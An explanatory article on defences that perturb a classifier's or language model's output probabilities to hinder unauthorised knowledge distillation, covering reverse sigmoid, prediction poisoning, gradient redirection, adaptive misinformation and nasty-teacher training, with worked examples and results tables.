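# Perturbing a Model's Output Probabilities to Defend Against Distillation

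## What does a student learn from the probabilities of wrong answers?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student learns from whatever the teacher returns, which may be a label, a list of probabilities or a page of text. Developers routinely use distillation to make a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. Anyone who can send a model inputs and read its outputs can train a student on them, even without the consent of the model's owner.

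An image classifier computes a probability for every class, and a service that publishes all of them gives an imitator more information than one that publishes only the most likely class. In a perturbation defence, the model's owner changes those probabilities, or the scores they are computed from, to weaken distillation. Researchers have built such defences for image classifiers since about 2018. In 2025 and 2026 they applied the idea to language models, which compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

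Commercial interest in preventing distillation is recent and very public. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) ran over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini. OpenAI also sent a memorandum that month to the US House Select Committee on China, and Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters quote its claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation, and Google mentioned defences that "can degrade student model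 performance", without describing them. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) later reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from the company's own early evidence that new methods cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. All these figures come from the accusers. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

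These campaigns mostly collect text. The one described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* sought the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from its users. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, told the Senate that distillation now commonly means prompting a model for training data, which differs somewhat from the technique of 2015. She also said that public information does not settle how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly says that a company distilling its own model may use the internal probabilities, while an unauthorised distiller often has only the outputs. Many providers now restrict the token probabilities they once released freely, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* by Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues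 (2026). A defence that alters released probabilities therefore directly affects services that still release them, but it affects a text-only service only if the alteration also changes which words the model picks.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. A function named the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In the notation of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, the probability of class *i* is

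$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of that class and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The exponential makes small differences between logits into large ratios between probabilities. Dividing by a temperature above 1 first shrinks the differences and so flattens the result.

A classifier with four classes might assign a photograph of a cat logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog, and 0 for both truck and ship.

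| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Probability at temperature 4 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At temperature 1, the four exponentials are about 403, 55, 1 and 1, so cat's probability is about 403/460, or 0.88. At temperature 4, the logits shrink to 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials become about 4.5, 2.7, 1 and 1, and cat's probability falls to a little under half. Raising the temperature makes the lower-ranked classes more visible without changing their order. But the temperature can be too high. At temperature 100, cat has a probability of 0.26 and truck 0.24, and as the temperature keeps rising, every class approaches 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of classes, as *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) also explains.

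The attacker does not need the service to raise the temperature. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant, which the softmax ignores. For example, the logarithm of 0.877/0.119 is 2, the difference between the logits 6 and 4. Anyone who receives precise probabilities at temperature 1 can take their logarithms, divide by 4 and apply the softmax to get the bottom row of the table. Hiding the logits while publishing the probabilities therefore provides almost no protection.

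### What "dog more than truck" teaches

A hard label for the photograph gives only the class, "cat". The teacher's probabilities also show that this cat looks something like a dog and hardly at all like a truck, because "dog" gets about 55 times the probability of "truck". In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier has a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. Such ratios show how the teacher generalises to pictures it has not seen. They also vary from one picture to the next. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that if the teacher's soft probabilities are high for several classes, the image probably lies close to the boundary between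 them.

To use this information, the student's training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is and that training tries to reduce. The standard distillation loss has two parts. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, write it for each training example in a form equivalent to

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{XE}(q', y)$$

$p$ is the teacher's distribution at temperature $T$, which provides the soft targets, and $q$ is the student's distribution at the same temperature. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. XE is the cross-entropy between the true label $y$ and $q'$, the student's distribution at temperature 1. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that $q'$ gives to the right class. The weight $\alpha$, between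 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The factor $T^2$ compensates for raising the temperature, which weakens the soft-target signal by roughly that factor. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the soft targets.

The KL term pulls every one of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the derivative makes this plain. Before the factor $T^2$, the derivative of the term with respect to the student's logit for class *i* is

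$$\frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the loss's derivative, so a logit falls when the student gives that class more probability than the teacher does and rises when the student gives it less. The logits stop changing only when the student's probability $q_i$ equals the teacher's $p_i$ for every class, including the wrong ones.

Suppose an untrained student, shown a photograph of a cat, gives each of the four classes a probability of 0.25. The hard label "cat" raises the logit for cat and lowers the other three equally, so it doesn't distinguish dog from truck. With the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1, the targets are 0.12 for dog and 0.002 for truck, so the dog logit still falls, but only about half as much as the truck logit. At temperature 4, the target for dog is 0.30, which is above the student's 0.25. The dog logit now rises while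 the truck and ship logits fall, so a picture of one class also trains the student on the others.

At very high temperatures, if each set of logits has a mean of zero, the derivative approaches $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit, so the student ends up matching the teacher's logits directly. This isn't always best for the student, because the teacher's own training hardly constrains the very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that a student with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while one with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. An attacker therefore has to find the right temperature by trial.

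In the same MNIST tests, the large teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets at temperature 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no regularisation (measures against overfitting), and soft targets are themselves a form of regularisation. The next experiment gives stronger evidence that a student learns from the probabilities of wrong answers. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because its learned bias for that class was much too low. After the researchers raised that one number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction using the test set. Even so, the student had learned to recognise a 3 only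 from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to that class on pictures of other digits.

The effect appeared in speech recognition as well as digit recognition. The same group distilled ten speech models into one, which reached 60.8% accuracy on short frames of sound, compared with 58.9% for a single model with ordinary training and 61.1% for the ten models together.

### What the defender wants to spoil, and for whom

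The teacher's owner needs to keep the top answer and the accuracy while making the rest of the distribution useless or harmful as training material. In the example, the service could return 0.88 for cat, 0.12 for ship and 0.002 for dog and truck. A customer who wants to know what is in the picture would notice nothing, but a student trained on many such answers would learn that cats resemble ships. A perturbation like this one, which never changes which class ranks first, is top-answer-preserving. A defender can also build the distortion into the teacher's weights, as Ma and colleagues did with their "nasty teacher", a classifier that stays accurate but gives misleading probabilities to the wrong classes.

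Some customers use the whole list of probabilities, so distorting it makes the output less useful to them. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, observe that many applications need the full set of scores and that adding random noise generally lowers the teacher's performance. The defender therefore needs distortions that hurt a student a lot relative to their size.

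The effect of a distortion on the student depends on what else the attacker has. He needs inputs to send, and may or may not have true labels for them. The service may return full probabilities or only the hard label, which here means the teacher's top answer and may be wrong. With true labels and full probabilities, he can use both parts of the loss, which is the usual set-up in experiments on image classifiers. Without true labels, he drops the cross-entropy part and trains on soft targets alone, which works even if none of the data is labelled. If the service returns only hard labels, he trains on those as if they were true. A defence that preserves the teacher's top answer does not block this, because it leaves the hard labels unchanged.

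Jandial and colleagues doubt that the owner can simply keep suitable training data out of an attacker's reach. Vendors may sell the same data twice, data can leak, large public collections such as ImageNet can replace private ones, and some techniques reconstruct training images from a model's answers. They in effect advise assuming that the attacker has suitable data, which seems prudent for anyone evaluating a defence.

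For language models, Libon and colleagues describe access in more detail. An attacker has a query budget (how many calls he can make), a data budget (how many different prompts he has) and an interface profile (what the service lets him send and what it sends back, including token probabilities). They set no limit on the work he does on his own computers, such as filtering the answers or training ten students and keeping the best, because the provider can't control what happens after an answer leaves its servers. They also distinguish passive attackers from adaptive ones. A passive attacker trains on the outputs as they arrive, using a standard recipe. An adaptive attacker knows or suspects that there is a defence, and changes his queries, data cleaning or training in response.

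### When has a defence worked?

Jandial and colleagues give two tests with different reference points. Stealing succeeds if the student is more accurate with the teacher's outputs than without them (the labels-only baseline). A method counts as a defence if the student does worse than it would have done with the undefended teacher. Both can hold at once, so a paper can truthfully report that a defence worked in an experiment where the theft also succeeded.

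Ma and colleagues reported results for both reference points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. MobileNetV2, a light network, reached 69.12% accuracy when it trained on the true labels with no teacher, and 73.11% with an ordinary ResNet-18, a larger network, as its teacher. A defence that lowered the student's accuracy to 71% would remove about half of that gain, but the attacker would still do better than without the teacher.

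An attacker with true labels need not end up below the 69.12% baseline, because he can ignore the teacher. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 in the loss removes the KL term and returns him to the baseline. Against him, the defence can therefore remove only the gain from distillation, here 3.99 percentage points. A student that finishes far below the baseline shows how badly poisoned outputs can hurt a passive attacker who never checks his work. An attacker who holds back a few labelled images from training can detect the damage and avoid that result.

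Four points is also close to the largest gain in those experiments. An ordinary ResNet-18 teacher added 3.07 points to another light network, ShuffleNetV2, on the same images, and 1.59 to a student with the same design as the teacher. On the easier CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the gains ran from 0.21 to 1.11 points. The gains are small partly because the student already has the teacher's entire training set with every label correct, so the teacher can add little. An attacker with many pictures and few labels depends on the teacher much more, and a defence could in principle lower the accuracy of that attacker's student by more than four points. How much more depends on how much the student can still learn from the top answers alone.

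## Can a service distort its probabilities at the moment it answers?

A perturbation defence is easiest to add at the last step before an answer leaves the server. The teacher computes its probabilities, and the server alters them before sending them to the customer. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published four prominent defences of this kind, almost entirely for image classifiers. In their experiments, the attacker has plenty of pictures but no true labels, so he has far more than four points of accuracy to lose. He trains his student on the returned probabilities, using a cross-entropy loss with the same gradient as the KL term.

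### Reverse sigmoid

At IBM, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, added a final layer that lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. If the teacher's true probability for class *j* is $y_j$, the service reports

$$\hat y_j = c\left(y_j - \beta\left[s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)\big) - \tfrac12\right]\right)$$

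Here $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $s^{-1}(y) = \log(y/(1-y))$ is its inverse. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $c$ rescales the list to add up to 1. The term in square brackets is zero when $y_j$ is one half, positive above that and negative below it.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the photograph of the cat gets these values:

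| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Reported probability | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Cat still ranks first, but truck now ranks above dog. This happens because, when $\gamma$ is below 1, the bracket rises so steeply near zero that subtracting it outweighs the rise in $y_j$ itself. Before rescaling, a true probability of zero becomes 0.5. The output falls to about 0.19 as the true probability approaches 0.05, then climbs again. A true 0.002 and a true 0.21 therefore both become 0.275, and an attacker who knows the formula can't tell from that number which of the two the teacher computed. With *K* classes, the attacker faces up to $2^K$ possible combinations for each picture.

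Lee and colleagues arrived at this shape by asking which change would most raise the loss of a student that already copies the teacher perfectly. The exact solution would destroy the probabilities altogether, so they used a softened version. They tested it on five image datasets and one of film reviews (IMDB), with 19,200 queries and a small convolutional network as the student for the images. Agreement in the table is the share of test inputs on which the student's top answer matches the original teacher's. All values are percentages.

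| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student agreement, no defence | 93 | 95 | 82 | 48 | 62 | 84 |
| Student agreement, with defence | 68 | 70 | 40 | 2 | 37 | 60 |
| Student accuracy, with defence | 68 | 66 | 36 | 2 | 31 | 60 |
| Teacher accuracy, before and after | 99, 99 | 87, 87 | 75, 73 | 43, 43 | 51, 51 | 81, 81 |

The students did badly. On CIFAR-100 the student was close to guessing, and 60% on the film reviews isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The teachers were also weak, even for 2018, partly because the researchers held back a third of the training pictures. The teacher's strength matters because this defence changes confident answers most. On CIFAR-10, the student finished 37 points below a protected teacher with 73% accuracy but only one point below a protected teacher with 22%, although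 the second student could not have fallen much further.

Reverse sigmoid also doesn't always preserve the model's top answer. With the constants used above, a class with a true probability near zero can overtake a leading class at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the protected teacher's top answer matched the original's on only 85% of the test images. Its accuracy fell by just two points, presumably because most of the changed answers were for images on which the teacher was unsure and often wrong.

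Honest users lose much more in the confidence scores. Lee and colleagues point out that the average error per class was below 0.2 on most datasets. But on MNIST, an average error of 0.17 across ten classes adds up to 1.7, and two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total. (The 0.48 they print for CIFAR-10 must be a mistake, because it would add up to 4.8.) When a protected MNIST classifier is almost certain of a digit, it reports a probability for that digit that is barely higher than the next one.

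This sum of absolute differences, called the L1 distance, became the standard measure of how much a perturbation degrades the user's answer. In the cat example it is about 0.75. Moving a probability of 0.1 from one class to another gives a distance of 0.2, because one entry falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. A service that promises to keep the distance below a limit $\varepsilon$ therefore also promises that no single probability is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

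### Prediction poisoning

A defender with a limit on how much it can change the probabilities in total has to choose which changes to make. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) proposed choosing those that turn the student's next training step furthest from the direction the undistorted probabilities would give.

A student with weights $w$ learns from an input $x$ by moving its weights a little in the direction

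$$u = \sum_k y_k \nabla_w \log F(x;w)_k = G^{\top} y$$

where $F(x;w)_k$ is the student's own probability for class *k*. The matrix $G$ has one row per class, and each row is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that class more likely. The student's step is thus an average of these rows, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The service can't touch the student's weights, but it chooses the numbers in the average. If it reports $\tilde y$ in place of $y$, the step becomes $G^{\top}\tilde y$. The defence solves

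$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\| \frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\|G^{\top}\tilde y\|_2} - \frac{G^{\top} y}{\|G^{\top} y\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

subject to $\tilde y_k \ge 0$, $\sum_k \tilde y_k = 1$ and $\|\tilde y - y\|_1 \le \varepsilon$. The quantity to maximise equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true step and the poisoned one, hence the method's other name, MAD, for "maximizing angular deviation".

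The problem has many poor local solutions, so Orekondy and colleagues use a shortcut. They try each of the *K* lists that put all the probability on one class, keep the one that gives the largest angle, and mix it into the true answer until the total change reaches the limit. If that class is "ship" and the limit is 0.5, the service returns 0.66 cat, 0.25 ship, 0.09 dog and 0.002 truck for the cat photograph.

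The constraints described so far don't protect the top answer. If the teacher is certain, a false class can overtake the true one only when the limit exceeds 1, but a prediction of 0.51 against 0.49 can flip once the limit exceeds 0.02. As the limit rises, honest users therefore get wrong answers on borderline images first. A variant, MAD-argmax, requires the original top class to stay first. This preserves accuracy, but anyone copying the model still receives the original hard labels.

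The experiments covered six image collections, with 50,000 queries each. The most effective attack used unrelated pictures, such as handwritten letters sent to a digit classifier. Without a defence, students trained this way reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST and 65.1% on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species on which the teacher scored 80.4%. Prediction poisoning reduced the MNIST student to 69.8%, while the teacher lost less than one point. On CUB-200, the student fell to 41.9% and the teacher lost two points. Random noise strong enough to push a student below 70% reduced the teacher's accuracy to 56.4%, whereas prediction poisoning lowered it by only about one point to achieve the same.

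These results required generous limits on how much the defender could change the probabilities. To bring the MNIST student's accuracy below 80%, the total change had to reach 0.95, compared with about 1.5 for reverse sigmoid and random noise. Orekondy and colleagues also measured the average angle between the true and poisoned steps, first on CIFAR-10 with a defender who knew the student's weights exactly, and then on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a defender who did not.

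| Limit on total change | Angle, student's weights known | Angle, student's weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.3–0.4° |
| 0.1 | 4.4° | 2.9–3.6° |
| 0.5 | 15.9° | 17–19° |
| 1.0 | 24.9° | 34–38° |
| 2.0 | 114.7° | 76–91° |

The two tests trained their students differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable row by row. In both, small limits had little effect. At an angle below 90°, the poisoned step still reduces the student's error on the true probabilities, but more slowly. When the defender knew the weights, the average step increased this error only at a limit of 2, which lets the service report any probabilities. A student can still end up badly wrong at a limit of 1, because it trains until it matches the false targets, even if it reaches them indirectly.

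### Gradient redirection

Prediction poisoning pushes the student away from the right direction without caring where it goes. The false steps for two pictures may therefore point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, instead choose a target direction $z$ in the space of the student's weights and solve

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^{\top}\tilde y,\ z\rangle$$

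under the same constraints. This problem is easier than the previous one because the objective is linear in $\tilde y$. Each class *k* has a fixed value, the *k*-th entry of $Gz$, which measures how far probability on that class moves the student towards $z$. The best list follows from a simple rule: add $\varepsilon/2$ to the most valuable class, and take the same amount from the least valuable classes, emptying each before moving on to the next. Suppose the classes in the cat example rank, from least to most valuable, truck, dog, cat, ship. With a limit of 0.5, the service takes everything from truck and dog and the remaining 0.13 from cat, and it reports 0.75 cat and 0.25 ship. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this rule always finds the best solution, which the shortcut in prediction poisoning does not guarantee.

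The defense uses a vector of ones for $z$, which pushes every weight of the student upwards. This direction has no meaning for the task, but it is the same for every picture, so the small pushes add up. In tests, this coordinated version clearly beat one that pushed each step against its own true direction.

Gradient redirection is also faster than prediction poisoning. Prediction poisoning needs the whole matrix $G$, which takes one backward pass through a network for every class. Orekondy and colleagues measured 816 milliseconds per answer on a collection with 256 object classes, compared with 5 milliseconds for the unprotected teacher. Gradient redirection needs only the product $Gz$, which takes about as much computation as three extra forward passes, whatever the number of classes. On CUB-200, Mazeika and colleagues needed 0.42 seconds per answer, compared with 2.66 seconds for prediction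 poisoning. Researchers later applied the idea of misdirecting gradients to language models. The difference in speed matters there because a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

### How well does a proxy student stand in for the real one?

Both methods require $G$, which depends on the weights of a student the defender never sees, so the defender has to compute it from a proxy student. This assumes that the attacker trains by following gradients on the reported probabilities, and that a change that misdirects the proxy also misdirects the real student. The second assumption is strong because the service answers each query only once, while the real student's weights change at every step and it may reuse the same answer for fifty or a hundred rounds of training.

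The two groups disagree about what makes a good proxy. Orekondy and colleagues found that an untrained network with random weights gave a better defence than proxies trained to roughly 25, 50 and 75% accuracy. They guessed that a network with a high loss provides a clearer signal. Mazeika and colleagues measured directly how much closer the perturbed answers brought the real student's steps to the target direction. Random proxies did very poorly on this measure. Proxies trained on the attacker's own queries did much better, particularly when training stopped after 10 of the usual 50 rounds. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that Orekondy and colleagues may have found training harmful because they trained their proxies on the teacher's data, which the attacker's student never sees.

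The design of the student's network seems to matter less. With a VGG16 proxy, prediction poisoning still worked on ResNet and DenseNet students. Gradient redirection lost almost none of its effectiveness when the proxy was a Wide ResNet and the student a VGG16. All of these are image networks of broadly similar kinds, so the tests don't show how well a proxy would work against a very different kind of student.

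The better proxy also requires a condition that a real service can hardly meet. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the attacker sends all his queries in one batch, so the defender can train the proxy on them before answering any. A public service has to answer queries as they arrive, and it can't tell whose queries to train on if the attacker imitates ordinary customers. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that the machine serving the answers would also need enough computing power to train a network. The published results for gradient redirection are best read as what the method achieves when the defender is unusually well informed.

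### Adaptive misinformation

A defender can avoid the proxy if attackers' queries look different from customers'. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that attackers without the teacher's training data send pictures that differ from that data, and that the teacher is usually less confident about such pictures. Their service returns false predictions only for unfamiliar queries.

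The false answers come from a second network, $\hat f$, which trains on the teacher's own data to give the correct class as little probability as possible, by minimising $-\log(1-\hat f(x)_y)$. The service then reports a mixture of that network and the teacher $f$:

$$y' = (1-a)\,f(x) + a\,\hat f(x), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the teacher's highest probability, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\nu$ is 1,000. Because $\nu$ is so large, the formula works almost like a switch. The false network contributes about 0.005% of the answer when the teacher's confidence is 0.01 above the threshold, and almost all of it when the confidence is 0.01 below. To sharpen the contrast, Kariyappa and Qureshi also train the teacher to give flat probabilities on a collection of outside pictures, so their method, unlike the other three, affects the teacher's training.

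Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defense cut student accuracy by up to 40 points while honest users lost less than half a point. On Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs in 17 classes, the student reached only 14.3%, against 63.6% with prediction poisoning. At that setting, however, both defenses lowered the teacher's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to about 91%. When Kariyappa and Qureshi made prediction poisoning strong enough that the teacher's top answers were all wrong, students on MNIST and Flowers-17 still reached nearly 50%, because the false answers remained correlated with the true ones. Their own defense uses a second network whose answers don't have this correlation with the teacher's.

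Raising the threshold catches more attackers, but also more customers who send a blurred or unusual picture. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reported that the teacher's accuracy was 91.56% without the defence, and 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at three increasingly strict settings.

The defence is also weaker when the attacker has pictures that match the teacher's classes. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on the bird dataset CUB-200, with settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by one point. When the attacker sent general object photographs, the defence cut the student's accuracy from 58.7% to 35.3%, further than gradient redirection, which left it at 42.1%. When the attacker sent pictures of matching bird classes, the student's accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 46.2%, about the same as with gradient redirection.

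### What honest users pay

Mazeika and colleagues tested all four defences in the same set-up, against an attacker whose pictures resemble the teacher's training data. The next table gives the student's accuracy in percent when the average total change is 0.1 or 0.5, and then when the defence lowers the teacher's accuracy by one point.

| | CIFAR-10: change 0.1 | CIFAR-10: change 0.5 | CIFAR-10: one point | CIFAR-100: change 0.1 | CIFAR-100: change 0.5 | CIFAR-100: one point |
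|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 91.0 | 90.7 | – | 63.7 | 62.0 | – |
| Prediction poisoning | 91.3 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 64.1 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 91.0 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 63.6 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Gradient redirection | 90.5 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

At a total change of 0.1, which many customers could probably accept, no defence lowered the student's accuracy by more than about one point. At 0.5, the best defence, with its well-informed proxy, lowered it by six to nine points. These 2022 results cover one standard recipe and mid-sized image networks, but the effects are far smaller than the headline figures in the earlier papers. The difference arises partly from the attacker's pictures and partly because the earlier figures measure the defence's harm to the service only by the teacher's accuracy.

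Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a defense harms customers, because raising the temperature, for example, can make the probabilities almost uniform without lowering accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues therefore left out results with a total change above 1, which is why reverse sigmoid has no entry in the one-point columns. Total change can also mislead, because it is averaged over the attacker's queries. For adaptive misinformation, this average overstates the harm to most customers, who send familiar pictures and get almost unaltered probabilities, and hides the harm to the few who get a false answer.

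Those few customers may have no way of noticing. Without the defence, a classifier gives low confidence for an unfamiliar picture, and adaptive misinformation replaces those low-confidence answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the two networks until their confidence levels look alike, so that an attacker can't tell true answers from false ones, but then the customer couldn't either. In the 2020 conference version of the paper, they concede that defences like theirs, including prediction poisoning, are unsuitable wherever the user relies on the confidence of a prediction for further processing.

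Such uses are common. Khaled and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts only when confidence passes a threshold. If the total change is limited to 0.5, the service could report a true probability of 0.95 as 0.70. A vehicle set to brake for a pedestrian at 0.9 would then not brake.

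## How is a nasty teacher trained, and what does it do to students?

Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection need a proxy student and extra computation for every answer. Ma and colleagues avoided both by building the distortion into the teacher's weights, so their nasty teacher answers queries as an ordinary classifier does, with no added step at the end. The extra computation happens during training instead, because the owner has to train two networks. The owner can keep the ordinary one, for example to distil small models from it, and give customers access to the nasty one.

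### Training a network to differ from an ordinary one

The owner first trains an ordinary classifier on his labelled data and freezes its weights. He then trains a second network on the same data, normally with the same architecture, to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{XE}(p', y) - \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$$

Here $p'$ is the new network's distribution at temperature 1, $p$ is its distribution at a higher temperature $\tau$, and $r$ is the frozen network's distribution at $\tau$. The cross-entropy term trains the new network to classify correctly. The KL term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the new network's softened probabilities move away from the frozen network's. In ordinary distillation the KL term has a plus sign and pulls the two networks' probabilities together. Ma and colleagues call their method self-undermining knowledge distillation because it pushes a network away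 from an ordinary network with the same architecture.

The weight $\omega$ sets how much importance the owner gives to misleading students relative to classifying well. Ma and colleagues used very small values of 0.004 for CIFAR-10, 0.005 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They set $\tau$ to 4 for CIFAR-10 and to 20 for the other two datasets.

The new network can keep the cross-entropy low while raising the KL divergence because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose the frozen network gives the photograph of the cat its usual logits of 6, 4, 0 and 0, and the new network moves the 4 from dog to truck. The probability of "cat" doesn't change, so the cross-entropy stays at 0.13, while the KL divergence at temperature 4 rises from 0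 to 0.19, which lowers the total loss. If truck's logit rises to 5.5, the divergence reaches 0.30.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasty logit | 6 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary probability at temperature 4 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Nasty probability at temperature 4 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The teacher still ranks cat first, but its probabilities now make the picture seem almost as much like a truck. A student that starts with 0.25 for every class would raise its truck logit on this picture and lower its dog and ship logits at the same rate.

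A truck logit of 5.5 exaggerates what the training would do. At temperature 1, the nasty network would give cat a probability of only 0.62, and the cross-entropy would rise to 0.48. With the weight used for CIFAR-10, the loss would be lower if truck stayed at 4. But the network can also raise the logit of the right class. Logits of 10, 0, 5.5 and 0 give cat a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, so a customer sees a confident, correct answer. At temperature 4, truck still gets 0.22, about four times as much as dog. Because the two terms of the loss use different temperatures, the network can learn false similarities that are almost invisible until someone softens the output.

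The derivative of the loss also helps to explain why such a small weight is enough. For the new network's logit for class *i*, the KL term contributes

$$-\,\omega\,\tau\,p_i\left[\log\frac{p_i}{r_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\right]$$

Since training moves a logit against the derivative, this term raises the logit of any class whose probability exceeds the frozen network's by a larger ratio than average. Once the score for truck exceeds its ordinary value, the term keeps pushing it up, and the factor $p_i$ makes the push stronger for classes that already have a lot of probability. The cross-entropy pushes every wrong class down in proportion to its probability at temperature 1. That downward push almost vanishes as the network becomes sure of the right class, so this term can shape the wrong-class scores even with a weight of 0.004.

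To find where the training had changed the network, Ma and colleagues plotted the 512 numbers that a nasty ResNet-18 computes for each picture just before its last layer. The classes were about as well separated as in an ordinary ResNet-18, but the logits, the class scores that the last layer produces, had shifted a lot. From this they concluded that the method mainly changes the last layer's weights. That fits with the small loss of accuracy, since the network still recognises the same things in a picture but converts them into different scores.

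### What it costs the teacher

| Teacher's accuracy (%), ordinary → nasty | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.13 → 94.56 | 77.44 → 77.42 | 58.73 → 57.77 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 78.12 → 77.14 | 62.01 → 60.06 |
| ResNeXt-29 | – | 81.85 → 80.26 | 62.81 → 60.21 |

The paper's introduction gives the teacher's loss of accuracy as less than 1%, and its discussion of the results gives it as about 2% at most. Both figures are too low, since three of the seven teachers lost more than one point and the ResNeXt-29 on Tiny-ImageNet lost 2.60. The smallest loss was 0.02 points, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. On both of the harder datasets, the loss grew with the accuracy of the ordinary teacher, which is a drawback for a defence meant to protect the best models.

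The owner's 2.60-point loss of accuracy seems large compared with what the attacker stood to gain. Distilling from an ordinary ResNeXt-29 on Tiny-ImageNet improved the three smaller students by 2.13 to 3.65 points over training on labels alone, so the owner gave up about as much accuracy as he sought to deny a rival who had the true labels.

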